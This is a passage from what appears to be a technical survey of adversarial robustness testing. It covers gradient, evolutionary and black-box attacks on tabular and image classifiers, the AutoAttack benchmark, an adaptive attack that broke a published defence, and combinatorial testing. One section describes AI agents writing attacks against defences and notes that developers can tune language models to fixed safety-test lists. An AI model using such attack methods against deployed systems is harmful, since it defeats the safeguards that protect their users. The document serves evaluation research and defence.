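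MOEVA is slow, so Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) first improved the gradient attack in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*. Their version, CAPGD, halves its step length when progress stalls, carries over part of the previous step, and starts once from the original record and once from a random point nearby. It also repairs the record after every step. Without the repair, one network kept 30.4% accuracy under the attack on the loan data instead of 6.3%, but removing it made almost no difference on the phishing and hospital data.

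The Constrained Adaptive Attack runs CAPGD on every record and then runs MOEVA on those that CAPGD couldn't break. In a comparison that also included a graph-search attack, only CAPGD broke 477 of the records and only MOEVA broke another 953. The combination was up to five times faster than MOEVA alone.

The team tested five neural network architectures for tabular data on four data sets, with an L2 budget of 0.5. They attacked only the most important class in each data set: phishing links, loans that borrowers failed to repay, botnet traffic, and patients who died. Invalid records counted as failed attacks. Each cell shows accuracy in percent before and after the attack.

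| Network | Phishing links | Loans | Botnet traffic | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 93.6 → 8.9 | 69.5 → 7.9 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 75.5 → 45.9 |
| RLN | 94.4 → 10.8 | 68.3 → 0.0 | 97.8 → 94.0 | 77.5 → 60.9 |
| VIME | 92.5 → 49.5 | 67.0 → 2.4 | 95.1 → 40.8 | 72.3 → 50.3 |
| STG | 93.3 → 58.0 | 66.4 → 53.6 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 77.6 → 63.8 |
| TabNet | 93.4 → 11.0 | 67.4 → 0.4 | 96.1 → 0.0 | 79.7 → 5.3 |

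The gradient attack CAPGD, used alone, found no adversarial examples in the botnet data. A tester who ran only that attack would have put TabNet's robust accuracy at 96.1%, when it was zero.

Some of the high scores in the table are also due to too short a search. RLN kept 94.0% on botnet traffic after MOEVA's standard 100 rounds, but fell below 40% after 200 rounds and to zero after 1,000. TabTransformer and STG remained robust even after 1,000 rounds.

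On the loan data, STG's accuracy under attack was 38.5% with a budget of 1 but 48.9% with a budget of 5, so the attack must have missed some failures at the larger budget.

Adversarial training helped in several cases. For example, it raised RLN's accuracy under attack on the loan data from 0.0% to 63.0%. But it severely damaged some models. TabNet's accuracy on unaltered botnet traffic fell to 0.2%, so it detected almost no botnets. An adversarially trained TabNet kept 91.8% accuracy on phishing links, but that is hard to interpret without its accuracy on legitimate links, because a model that labelled every link as phishing would score 100%.

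### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models, a newer type, don't need training on each data set. They learn from large numbers of artificial tables, then classify a new record by reading it together with labelled ones. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with the Constrained Adaptive Attack. They left out the botnet data because it has more features than these models can handle. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the attack for these two models, two tree-based models and STG.

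| Model | Phishing links | Loans | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 96.7 → 20.2 | 59.6 → 10.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 97.4 → 16.3 | 67.9 → 10.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| Random forest | 95.9 → 48.3 | 64.6 → 27.5 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| STG | 93.3 → 56.9 | 66.0 → 52.6 | 77.6 → 63.6 |

The foundation models are about as easy to attack as XGBoost and much easier than STG. TabICL again shows that testing with only a gradient attack can make a model look more robust than it is. Its accuracy on phishing links was 82.9% under CAPGD, a gradient attack, but 20.2% under the full attack.

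An attacker may not need access to the foundation model. Loan records altered to fool another model, VIME, reduced accuracy to 9.9% for TabPFNv2 and 8.8% for TabICL, about as low as direct attacks did.

Djilani and colleagues didn't use CaFA, another attack on tabular data, because it can't handle as many rules as these data sets have. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), CaFA finds rules in the data, alters the record, and then uses a solver to make the altered record follow the rules.

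### Benchmarks that leave out some of the rules

Some recent benchmarks still use attacks designed for images. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested five of these attacks against four models on eleven data sets. It didn't enforce rules between features, but it measured how far the altered records strayed from the normal data. In the census and criminal-justice data, almost every record altered by the three L-infinity attacks was a statistical outlier. This doesn't show how many records broke a rule, because an outlier can be a real but unusual person. Still, success rates from such attacks are weak evidence of what a real attacker could do.

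Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) present AURORA, a tool that discounts attacks whose records are invalid or too far from the original, in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*. They tested a network-intrusion detector that uses two numerical and two categorical features. HopSkipJump, a black-box attack, changed 81.8% of the detector's predictions, but it wrote numbers as high as 247,739 into columns that can hold only 0 or 1. AURORA's discount reduced the 81.8% to 0.12%.

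When Silva and colleagues rounded the values and restored valid categories after the attack, HopSkipJump still changed 42.9% of the predictions. A2PM, an attack that takes the structure of tables into account, changed 89.2%. AURORA's worst-case robustness score was 73 out of 100 with the unsuitable attacks and 13 with the suitable ones. Silva and colleagues warn that a tester who uses unsuitable attacks could mistake the model for a robust one. AURORA doesn't yet check rules that link different features, such as the instalment formula.

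### Valid features without a real object

All these attacks edit the model's numeric inputs, not the loan application, web link or program they describe. Real objects obey all correct rules, but a row of numbers can obey every listed rule without describing a real object. For example, if no rule links age to employment, a 30-year-old with 25 years in the same job passes the check.

Even with a complete list, the attacker may not know how to produce an object with the chosen features. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. For example, a phishing detector may use a link's length and its page rank. The attacker can choose the length but can't set the page rank by typing a different address.

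Problem-space attacks avoid this difficulty by changing the object itself, such as the code of a malicious program, and then calculating its features. These attacks need transformations designed for each field and take far more computation, so Simonetto and colleagues recommend a less demanding substitute, which is to change the features directly while following the rules that tie them together.

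Rules can also be too strict. For the loan data, each feature must fall between its lowest and highest training values, which excludes a real applicant whose income is slightly higher than any in the training set.

Robust accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper bound only for the rules as written. If the rules are too loose, the attack may count failures on inputs that cannot exist, and true robust accuracy may be higher than measured. A tester can confirm that a particular failure is possible by building the object, extracting its features again and running the model on them.

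## Searching over all features at once

Both kinds of sweep try a list of changes that the tester chose beforehand. A joint search uses the result of each step to choose the next, and it can change every feature. The best-known method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which essentially repeats FGSM in many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each one.

### Projected gradient descent

Each step of PGD computes

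xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + α × sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y))).

In words, the attack repeats four operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current, already altered input.
2. Move every feature by the step length α, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
3. Apply P, the projection, which brings the result back within the budget. For an L-infinity budget, P clips each feature separately. If a pixel started at 100 and the budget is 8, a value of 110 becomes 108.
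4. Run the model, and stop if its answer is wrong.

(The name is misleading, because the attack climbs. Descent would lower the loss.)

Every step moves all features by the same amount, but a feature can go up in one step and down in the next, so features can end up at different distances from where they started. This is impossible along a single FGSM direction. The short steps also help find failures that occur partway along the FGSM direction but disappear before the full step.

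PGD can still go wrong at the start. Take the earlier model with the score 5 − a − b − 6 × sin²(20c), where each feature starts at 0 and may move by up to 0.1. FGSM got no lower than 4.8, because the slope along c is zero at the original input. PGD from the same point does no better, since c never moves. But suppose it starts with c at 0.01 and takes steps of 0.02:

| Step | a | b | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
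| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 4.76 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 3.05 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | −0.95 |

Evaluators therefore usually start PGD from a random point within the budget. Many also use random restarts, running it from several such points and counting the input as broken if any run succeeds. Restarts help when the first gradient is zero or misleading, and they give the attack more chances when the loss has many low peaks, as it does for rotated images.

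Restarts can take up most of the computing time. Scionis and colleagues let an algorithm divide 12,000 model passes per image among several L-infinity attacks to find the smallest harmful changes. The algorithm gave 8,700 of the passes, or 73%, to restarts.

### Choosing the step length

A badly chosen step length α can make PGD weaker than FGSM. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) observed this in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, using a small neural network that detects attacks in network traffic. They always used ten steps and varied α, measuring changes to each feature in units of its standard deviation. The last column is accuracy in percent, averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.30.

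| Attack | Furthest a feature can move | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.30 | 71.3 |
| PGD, α = 0.005 | 0.05 | 77.6 |
| PGD, α = 0.01 | 0.10 | 76.1 |
| PGD, α = 0.02 | 0.20 | 72.4 |
| PGD, α = 0.05 | 0.30 | 67.9 |
| PGD, α = 0.10 | 0.30 | 67.4 |

PGD's short steps explain the pattern better than clipping at the edge of the budget, the cause Rajhans and Khawarey give. Ten PGD steps of 0.01 cover at most 0.10, a third of the largest budget, while FGSM uses all of it. PGD overtook FGSM once its steps were long enough to reach the edge with some distance left for changing direction.

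Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with long steps and, when progress stalls, automatically halves the step length and returns to the best point so far. The long steps let it cross the whole perturbation budget, and the short ones let it find narrow failing regions that a sweep with a few fixed step lengths would jump over.

### Changing the loss function

Restarts and better steps cannot fix every vanishing gradient. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. None of the models had any defence against attacks, yet one, a ResNet-20, appeared 100% robust at a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the whole image.

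The cause was rounding. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends on the probability the model gives to the right answer. For one image, the model's raw scores were 49.2 for the right answer and −48.6 for the wrong one, which makes the probability of the wrong answer about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. The computer rounded that to zero, and the probability of the right answer became exactly 1, so the gradient was zero and the attack had no direction to follow. A random start often leads to another point with the same problem.

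Mahmood and colleagues switched to a loss based on the difference between the two raw scores (here 97.8). This loss still has a usable slope and is a two-class version of the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. They ran APGD with both losses against ResNet-20 models trained on two data sets. The table shows robust accuracy in percent.

| Training images | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
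|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bubbles | Cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Clear bubbles | DLR | 100 | 99.5 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Also borderline marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| Also borderline marks | DLR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With cross-entropy, the second model's measured accuracy rose from 16.8% to 64.7% as the budget grew. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, so this was a warning sign even without the second loss. Another easy check is to test at an unlimited budget, where any accuracy above zero means the attack is failing.

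Training methods can also make networks look more robust under PGD than they are. *Guidance Through Surrogate* describes networks trained with FGSM from a distant random start. Under a 20-step PGD attack, their accuracy was 0% without label smoothing and about 75% with heavy label smoothing. Most of this effect went away when the training attack took ten steps instead of one.

### AutoAttack

Since each attack has its own blind spots, evaluators often run several. AutoAttack is the most common package, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the current standard tool of RobustBench. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts:

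- APGD with cross-entropy, which accepts any wrong answer
- APGD with the DLR loss, which pushes towards one chosen wrong answer at a time
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary
- Square, a random search that uses no gradients

AutoAttack combines several attacks and keeps the worst result for each image. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another breaks images 31 to 65. Robust accuracy is 60% under the first attack alone, 65% under the second alone, and 35% when both are used. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), many models that had seemed reliable scored significantly lower once AutoAttack became available.

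The settings are fixed so that every team runs the same test and nobody can weaken it by choosing bad step lengths, but some teams trim it to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, attacks a quarter of the test images and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40. That may be enough to compare models within one paper, but the scores aren't comparable with those on RobustBench.

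AutoAttack comes close to the best known attacks on adversarially trained models. Scionis and colleagues compared it with a pool of seven attack algorithms, using a score on which 100% means matching the pool's best result on every image. On 13 models that they hadn't used to design their own attack suites, AutoAttack scored 98.3% to 99.7% for L-infinity budgets and as low as 93.7% for L2. Their largest suite, with 12,000 passes per image, matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models for L-infinity, 12 for L2 and all 13 for L1.

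This comparison probably favours the new suites a little, because their attacks come from the pool that defines 100%. It also uses an estimate of AutoAttack's curve based on ten budgets per model. Still, a gap of one or two points for L-infinity suggests that AutoAttack misses little on models of this kind. It can miss far more when a defence is unusual.

### A defence that AutoAttack overrated

"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" is a 2024 defence for image classifiers. It makes copies of the image at several resolutions, adds random noise to them, and attaches a separate classifier to each of several layers of the network. A rule called CrossMax combines the classifiers' scores. It rescales the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes the third-highest score for each class.

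Under AutoAttack, the defence appeared to keep 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes. Its gradients also looked meaningful to people. For example, when an attack changed a blank image so that the model would classify it as a cat, the result had cat-like features. Many robust models share this property, so it seemed to support the high scores.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* applied two diagnostics: the plot of the spiky loss surface described earlier, and a unit test for the attack. For the unit test, the team replaced the model's last layer with one that guarantees a nearby adversarial example for every input, then ran the original attack code. The attack succeeded on only 60% of the inputs, so it was too weak to support a claim of robustness.

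The team then built an adaptive attack, which is one designed for this particular defence. The table shows accuracy in percent on 100 images. From PGD onwards, each row adds to the one above it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Attack a copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Average the gradient over the random noise | 27.5 | 19.5 |
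| More steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax during the attack. The team replaced it with a plain average, attacked that easier model, and then tested the altered images on the real defence. CrossMax had been hiding the useful gradient without making the model much more robust. Averaging gradients over several runs also helps, because each run of the defence adds different noise and a single gradient partly reflects chance.

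A second attack based on APGD brought accuracy down to 13.8% and 15.9%. Taking the worse result of the two attacks for each image lowered it to 10.9% and 13.6%. The attacks used only existing techniques but took much more computation. The final PGD attack ran for up to 400 steps and averaged up to 100 gradients per step, for a total of up to 40,000 gradients per image.

Adaptive attacks can also overstate a weakness. The first version of the re-evaluation contained a bug that allowed changes up to ten times too large. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured its budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the mistake. In the corrected version, the PGD attack saves its final images, and a separate program checks the size of the changes and runs the defence on the images.

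### AI agents as attackers

Adaptive attacks take experts time to write, so researchers have tried to automate them. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested whether AI agents could write working attacks when given the code of published defences. The best agent followed four steps modelled on a human expert's approach. It broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises, but only 9 of 51 from real research code. Earlier general-purpose coding agents broke none.

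The gap suggests that the AI agents struggled more with untidy code than with the ideas behind the attacks. These figures date from March 2025, and agents have become much better programmers since then, so current ones could probably break more.

Testing a language model on a fixed list of prompts has a similar problem to a sweep, because the tester chooses every prompt before seeing how the model responds. Passing the test shows how the model handles those prompts, but not how it handles other combinations or wordings. Developers can also tune a model to the list without making it safer in general. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) reports that most tests of defences for AI agents are still static in this sense, and that many defences fail soon after release because nobody had tested them against an attacker who knew how they worked.

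### Searching without gradients

An attacker who can only send inputs and read the model's scores has to search by trial and error. The simplest joint search of this kind is SimBA, short for Simple Black-box Attack, which works through the features in random order:

```
z = copy of x
for each feature i, in random order:
    for each change c in (+step, −step):
        if adding c to z[i] lowers the model's score for y:
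            keep the change in z
            if model(z) ≠ y: record failure z and stop
            go to the next feature
```

SimBA is a coordinate search that accepts the first useful change it finds, so it needs only one or two queries per feature. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a full pass takes between 3,072 and 6,144 queries and can keep thousands of changes. A version that always looks for the best change would need about 6,144 queries for each change it keeps. SimBA is faster, but it sometimes keeps a poor change that interferes with a better one later.

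Square picks a random square region of the image, pushes the colours inside it up or down to the limit of the perturbation budget, and keeps the change if the loss rises. The squares get smaller as the search goes on, and each attempt takes one query. Because many pixels change together, Square can find combinations of changes that have no effect individually, but finding a failure that needs a precise pattern depends on luck.

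ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, estimates the gradient from queries. For each feature j, it makes a tiny change h and measures the slope:

ĝⱼ = (L(x + h in feature j) − L(x)) / h

ZOO runs a single-feature sweep with very small steps, combines the results into one step across all features, and then measures again from the new point. With d features, each full estimate takes d + 1 queries, or 3,073 for a CIFAR-10 image, so twenty steps would take 61,460.

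Evolutionary searches, such as MOEVA, don't need gradients. The number of model evaluations they require is the population size times the number of rounds. The usual mistake is to stop the search too early.

| Search | Queries for one step on a CIFAR-10 image | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Best-first coordinate search | About 6,144 | Stalls when no single change helps |
| SimBA | 1 or 2 | Also stalls, and may keep poor early changes |
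| Square | 1 | Misses failures that need a precise pattern |
| ZOO | 3,073 | Finds no slope on a flat surface |
| Evolutionary search | One per new candidate | Stops before the population has improved enough |

### ZOO and Square on security classifiers

Rajhans and Khawarey compared ZOO and Square on two kinds of tree ensemble, XGBoost and random forests, that detect phishing links and malicious network traffic. They also ran HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's final answer, not its scores. The table shows accuracy in percent, again averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.30 standard deviations per feature.

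| Data and model | No attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, XGBoost | 98.1 | 98.0 | 65.3 | 36.2 |
| Phishing, random forest | 97.7 | 91.5 | 80.5 | 79.3 |
| UNSW-NB15 traffic, XGBoost | 97.4 | 88.6 | 80.6 | 29.9 |
| UNSW-NB15 traffic, random forest | 96.4 | 80.6 | 84.4 | 18.4 |
| Internet-of-things traffic, XGBoost | 99.8 | 97.3 | 51.6 | 46.0 |
| Internet-of-things traffic, random forest | 99.8 | 67.9 | 51.7 | 48.2 |
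| Encrypted traffic, XGBoost | 99.9 | 99.7 | 89.4 | 43.8 |
| Encrypted traffic, random forest | 99.8 | 65.4 | 61.9 | 49.2 |

ZOO makes XGBoost look almost invulnerable on three of the four data sets because XGBoost uses decision trees, which test whether features exceed thresholds, such as 60 characters for the length of a link. A tree's output stays the same until a feature crosses a threshold, so ZOO's tiny changes nearly always give a slope of zero. Square makes larger changes, which do cross thresholds.

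More queries don't close the gap between ZOO and Square on XGBoost. On the phishing data, ZOO had 980 queries per budget, compared with 150 for Square. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps left XGBoost's score unchanged. Across five repetitions with different random seeds, the gap averaged between 53 and 58 points on every data set.

The choice of attack also changes which model looks safer. XGBoost beats the random forest on all four data sets under ZOO but loses on three of them under Square. These attacks ignored the rules that tie features together, so some of the successful records may be impossible, and the true accuracy could be higher than the accuracy measured under Square.

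### When greedy search is close to the best

A greedy search makes whichever change looks best at each step, so it stalls on the earlier score 3 − 4ab, where no first change helps.

This can't happen if the effects of changes have diminishing returns, a condition that mathematicians call submodularity. Let f(S) be the most that an attacker can gain by changing only the features in the set S. The function f is submodular if, whenever X is a subset of Y and i is a feature outside Y,

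f(X ∪ {i}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {i}) − f(Y).

In other words, a change never helps more after other changes than before them. The score 3 − 4ab breaks this condition, because changing b gains 0 at first but 4 once a has changed.

If the condition holds, a greedy search that makes m changes achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest gain possible with m changes. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, applied this classic result to attacks that replace words in a text. They proved that the problem is NP-hard in general, but that two kinds of text classifier are submodular under certain conditions:

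- **A simplified convolutional network**, which scores short windows of words and keeps the highest score from each filter. The windows must not overlap, the final weights must not be negative, and the attacker may only use replacements that raise every filter's response. The network must also have no dropout or softmax layer.
- **A simple recurrent network**, which reads one word at a time. Its memory must be a single number, its recurrent and output weights must be positive, and its activation function must never decrease and must flatten out as its input grows.

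Even when the 63% guarantee holds, greedy search can miss failures. Suppose the attacker needs a gain of 3 and the best five changes achieve 4. Greedy search is guaranteed to reach only about 2.5, so the model may wrongly pass the test.

Submodularity also lets a single-feature sweep prove safety against a given number of changes, provided that the sweep tried every allowed replacement for every word. The joint gain from several changes can't exceed the sum of their separate gains. If the five largest single gains are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, five changes can gain at most 0.9, so an attacker who needs a gain of 1 can't succeed with five changes.

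Real text classifiers rarely meet the conditions, and the two networks that Lei and colleagues attacked didn't meet them either, because one used dropout and the other had 512 memory units. They compared three ways of choosing replacements on the first, a convolutional network, while changing up to 20% of the words. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Data | All words from one gradient | One word per step | Up to five words per step |
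|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 12.8 | 28.4 | 45.4 |
| Emails | 3.4 | 24.9 | 45.3 |
| Restaurant and shop reviews | 9.1 | 45.0 | 55.9 |

The first method resembles a fixed-direction sweep because it relies only on the gradient at the original text. The third recomputes the gradient at each step to pick five promising words, then tries combinations of their replacements. It was three to five times faster than the one-word search.

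Lei and colleagues think that dropout explains part of the difference in the last two columns. It made the network's output slightly random, so the small gain from a single word could get lost in the noise. The difference may therefore not be due entirely to interactions between words.

### Failures that standard joint attacks miss

Even a search over all features can use its budget badly. *Don't Waste the Noise* (Shirian and Vadaei, 2026) tested this by giving each attack an L1 budget shared across all the colour values and capping the change at each pixel at about 12/255. The average change per value could be at most 4/255, so an attack could exceed that in some parts of the image only by changing others less.

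The method first computes the gradient on the original image to see where the model is most sensitive. It then adds a term to the loss that rewards changes in places of above-average sensitivity and penalises changes elsewhere. The set of allowed changes stays the same. The table shows each attack's success rate in percent on three robust CIFAR-10 models. Every attack used 50 steps and a single start. PMA is a gradient attack that uses the gap between the class probabilities as its loss.

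| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | PMA | Importance-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 | 8.6 | 10.3 | 9.8 | 18.0 |
| WRN-28-10 | 10.8 | 12.8 | 12.5 | 20.3 |
| XCiT-S12 | 15.1 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 22.5 |

The guided attack gained 7.5 to 9.4 percentage points over the single attacks on the first two models and 5.5 to 7.4 points on the third. The standard attacks spread their changes almost evenly, with about 11% of the total in the most sensitive tenth of the image, while the guided attack put 25% to 30% there.

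Part of the gain came from spreading the changes less evenly. In a smaller test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the attack succeeded on 10.2% of images without guidance, 14.2% with a randomly shuffled sensitivity map and 19.6% with the real one. The improvement didn't come from the extra gradient, because running one fewer attack step to compensate left the success rate unchanged.

A version of APGD designed for L1 budgets is stronger than the guided attack under this budget. Shirian and Vadaei adapted it to the same pixel caps, and it broke 32.6% of the images on WRN-94-16, while ordinary APGD broke at most 10.3%. An evaluator who used only ordinary APGD would report 89.7% robust accuracy on those images, although the true figure is no higher than 67.5%.

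## Choosing which combinations to test

When the changes have names, such as blur, fog or rotation, a tester can also plan the combinations in advance, but there can be too many to test. Ten kinds of change at six levels each, where level 0 means no change, give 6¹⁰ or about 60 million combinations to run on every test image.

Trying every pair of levels takes far fewer tests than trying every full combination. Any two of the ten changes have 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of levels, and each test includes only one of them, so covering them all takes at least 36 tests. The other eight changes may add little to this, because each test sets all ten levels and so covers 45 pairs. A single-feature sweep of the same ten changes takes 51 tests, including one with no change.

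### Covering arrays

A covering array is a table of tests with one row per test and one column per factor, meaning anything the tester varies. It has strength t if, for any t columns, every combination of their levels appears in at least one row. Testers call this t-way testing, or pairwise testing when t is 2. The t-way coverage of any set of tests is the share of these combinations that it contains.

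Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide published by NIST, give a small array for three on/off switches. Suppose the switches are blur, fog and rotation. To build the array, write down the four combinations of blur and fog, then turn rotation on whenever exactly one of the other two is on:

| Test | Blur | Fog | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
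| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

Any two columns contain all four on/off combinations, so four tests cover every pair, while testing all combinations would take eight. A single-feature sweep would also take four tests but would never turn on two changes together.

The array never applies all three changes at once or just one by itself. It would miss a failure under blur alone if fog and rotation both helped the model, as some changes did in the robot tests. Testing each change alone would catch such failures and add only three tests.

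The savings grow quickly with the number of factors. For ten on/off settings, Kuhn and colleagues show an array that covers every combination of three settings in 13 tests instead of 1,024. In general, the number of tests grows in proportion to

vᵗ × log n

for n factors with v levels each. Extra factors therefore cost little, but raising t by one multiplies the number of tests by about v. With six levels, the minimum rises from 36 tests for pairs to 216 for triples and 46,656 for six-way combinations.

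Real arrays are usually larger than the minimum. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) explains that mathematicians know the smallest possible size only in special cases. One of the paper's arrays covers all pairs of 13 factors at seven levels in 76 tests. Its rules for shrinking an array reduce this to 74 tests for ten changes at six levels.

Random tests also cover most combinations, but covering the last few takes many tests. For ten factors with four levels each, Kuhn and colleagues report that a covering array covers all three-way combinations in 151 tests, while random tests need more than 900.

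### How many factors software failures involve

Pairwise testing is only useful if most failures need no more than two factors. This is often true in ordinary software, because a fault may be in a branch of code that runs only when, for example, pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. The table shows the percentage of reported failures that needed no more than a given number of conditions.

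| Software | Reports | One | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four | Most needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 109 | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 4 |
| NASA data system | 329 | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 4 |
| Mozilla web browser | 194 | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 6 |
| Apache web server | 171 | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 6 |

The browser and server figures come from *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing* (Kuhn and Reilly, 2002), which used bug reports to count the conditions needed to reproduce each failure. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) did the same for a NASA system still in development. That paper's medical figures come from a study of 15 years of US recalls, in which only 109 of 342 records had enough detail.

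NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* lists two more data sets. One covers network security, where pairs were enough to trigger only 62% of failures. The other covers a module of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but researchers had planted its errors, so it is weaker evidence about natural faults.

Most failures involve one or two factors, and progressively fewer involve three or more, a pattern NIST calls the interaction rule. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends testing all four-way to six-way combinations for strong assurance, but says this does not guarantee finding every defect.

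Kuhn and Reilly point out that the counts could be wrong in either direction. Simple bugs may be over-represented because they are easier to find. On the other hand, many server reports listed a set of configuration settings when perhaps only one or two of them mattered.

### Whether the rule holds for neural networks

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo say that t-way testing is as good as exhaustive testing if no failure depends on more than t factors, the factors have few discrete values, and the order of events doesn't matter. Neural networks often don't meet the first two conditions.

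The interaction rule may hold because most branches in software depend on few variables. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei counted 7,685 conditions in "if" and "while" statements in avionics code, and 94% of them used at most two variables. But a unit in a neural network may add up hundreds of inputs. Suppose each feature in the linear model with 100 equal weights and a margin of 5 can either stay fixed or move by 0.06 in the harmful direction. The model fails only when at least 84 features move. A six-way array guarantees that any six features will move together in some test, but it doesn't guarantee a test in which 84 do.

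The rule is more plausible for a handful of named changes, such as fog and rotation. But the tester still has to divide each change into levels, and a failure may lie between them, as with the scattered rotation angles that fool image classifiers. Different images also fail under different settings, so the tester has to run the whole array on each image. An array of 74 tests on 10,000 images takes 740,000 model calls.

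Critics have also argued that coverage isn't related to a network's errors on natural inputs. Cody, Lanus and colleagues tested this in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022), using a network trained on upright handwritten digits. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its region on a map of similar images. They rotated the test images and separated out those with a pair of factor values that never occurred together in the training data. The table shows accuracy in percent.

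| Rotation | All pairs seen in training | At least one new pair |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96 | 81 |
| 45° | 49 | 18 |
| 90° | 21 | 9 |

Images with new pairs were clearly harder, so coverage can help find difficult test data. But the network also got 79% of the fully covered images wrong at 90 degrees, so covering all pairs is no evidence that a model is safe. The result also depends on the choice of factors. Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error when they left out the map region as a factor. They didn't test deliberate attacks.

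Tests can also cover combinations of units inside the network. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) treated each unit as either on or off and generated images that put pairs of units into all four combined states. By the last layer, about 10% of the generated images fooled the two networks tested. Random changes fooled neither network, but this comparison is unfair to random testing because Ma and colleagues had first removed every image on which random changes succeeded. Their method also used a solver to keep each change small, so it's unclear how much the coverage itself contributed.

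### Predicting larger combinations from smaller ones

In *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026), the TestifAI tool runs every test with one or two changes and uses the results to estimate the model's accuracy under three or four changes at once.

With three possible changes at six levels each, including zero, there are 216 tests: one with no change, 15 with one change, 75 with two and 125 with three. TestifAI runs the 91 tests with at most two changes and predicts the other 125, which reduces the number of tests run by 58%. With four possible changes, there are 1,296 tests, and it needs to run only 171.

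The simplest way to predict a model's accuracy under combined changes is to assume that the changes act independently. If a model is 90% accurate under one change and 80% accurate under another, its predicted accuracy under both is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. Adding a third change, under which the model is 70% accurate, lowers the prediction to 50.4%.

This baseline counts the model's ordinary errors more than once. One model that Arif and colleagues tested is 82.2% accurate on unaltered images. If two changes didn't reduce its accuracy, the baseline would still predict 67.6% accuracy (0.822 × 0.822) for the combination. The formula used earlier for rotation and translation avoids this by dividing by the accuracy on unaltered images.

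To check for independence, a tester can compare the predictions for two changes with the measured results, using a chi-squared test:

χ² = Σ (measured − predicted)² / (predicted × (1 − predicted) / N)

N is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over all the settings checked. If the changes are independent, each setting adds about 1 on average. If the prediction is 0.72 and the measured accuracy is 0.69, the setting adds about 4.5 with 1,000 inputs and about 45 with 10,000, so even small departures from independence will show up in a large data set.

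Three changes may not be independent even if every pair passes the check, though Arif and colleagues consider independence likely in that case. For example, a model could be 100% accurate under any two changes and fail whenever all three occur together. It would pass every pairwise check, and the formula would predict 100% accuracy for the triple.

For changes that aren't independent, TestifAI trains a random forest of 100 decision trees. Each training example consists of the severity levels applied to one input and whether the model's answer was correct. The forest estimates the share of correct answers at levels that weren't in its training data.

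Arif and colleagues tried this on five benchmarks. They used the first three changes in each row for the three-way tests and all four for the four-way tests.

| Task | Model | Accuracy without changes (%) | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
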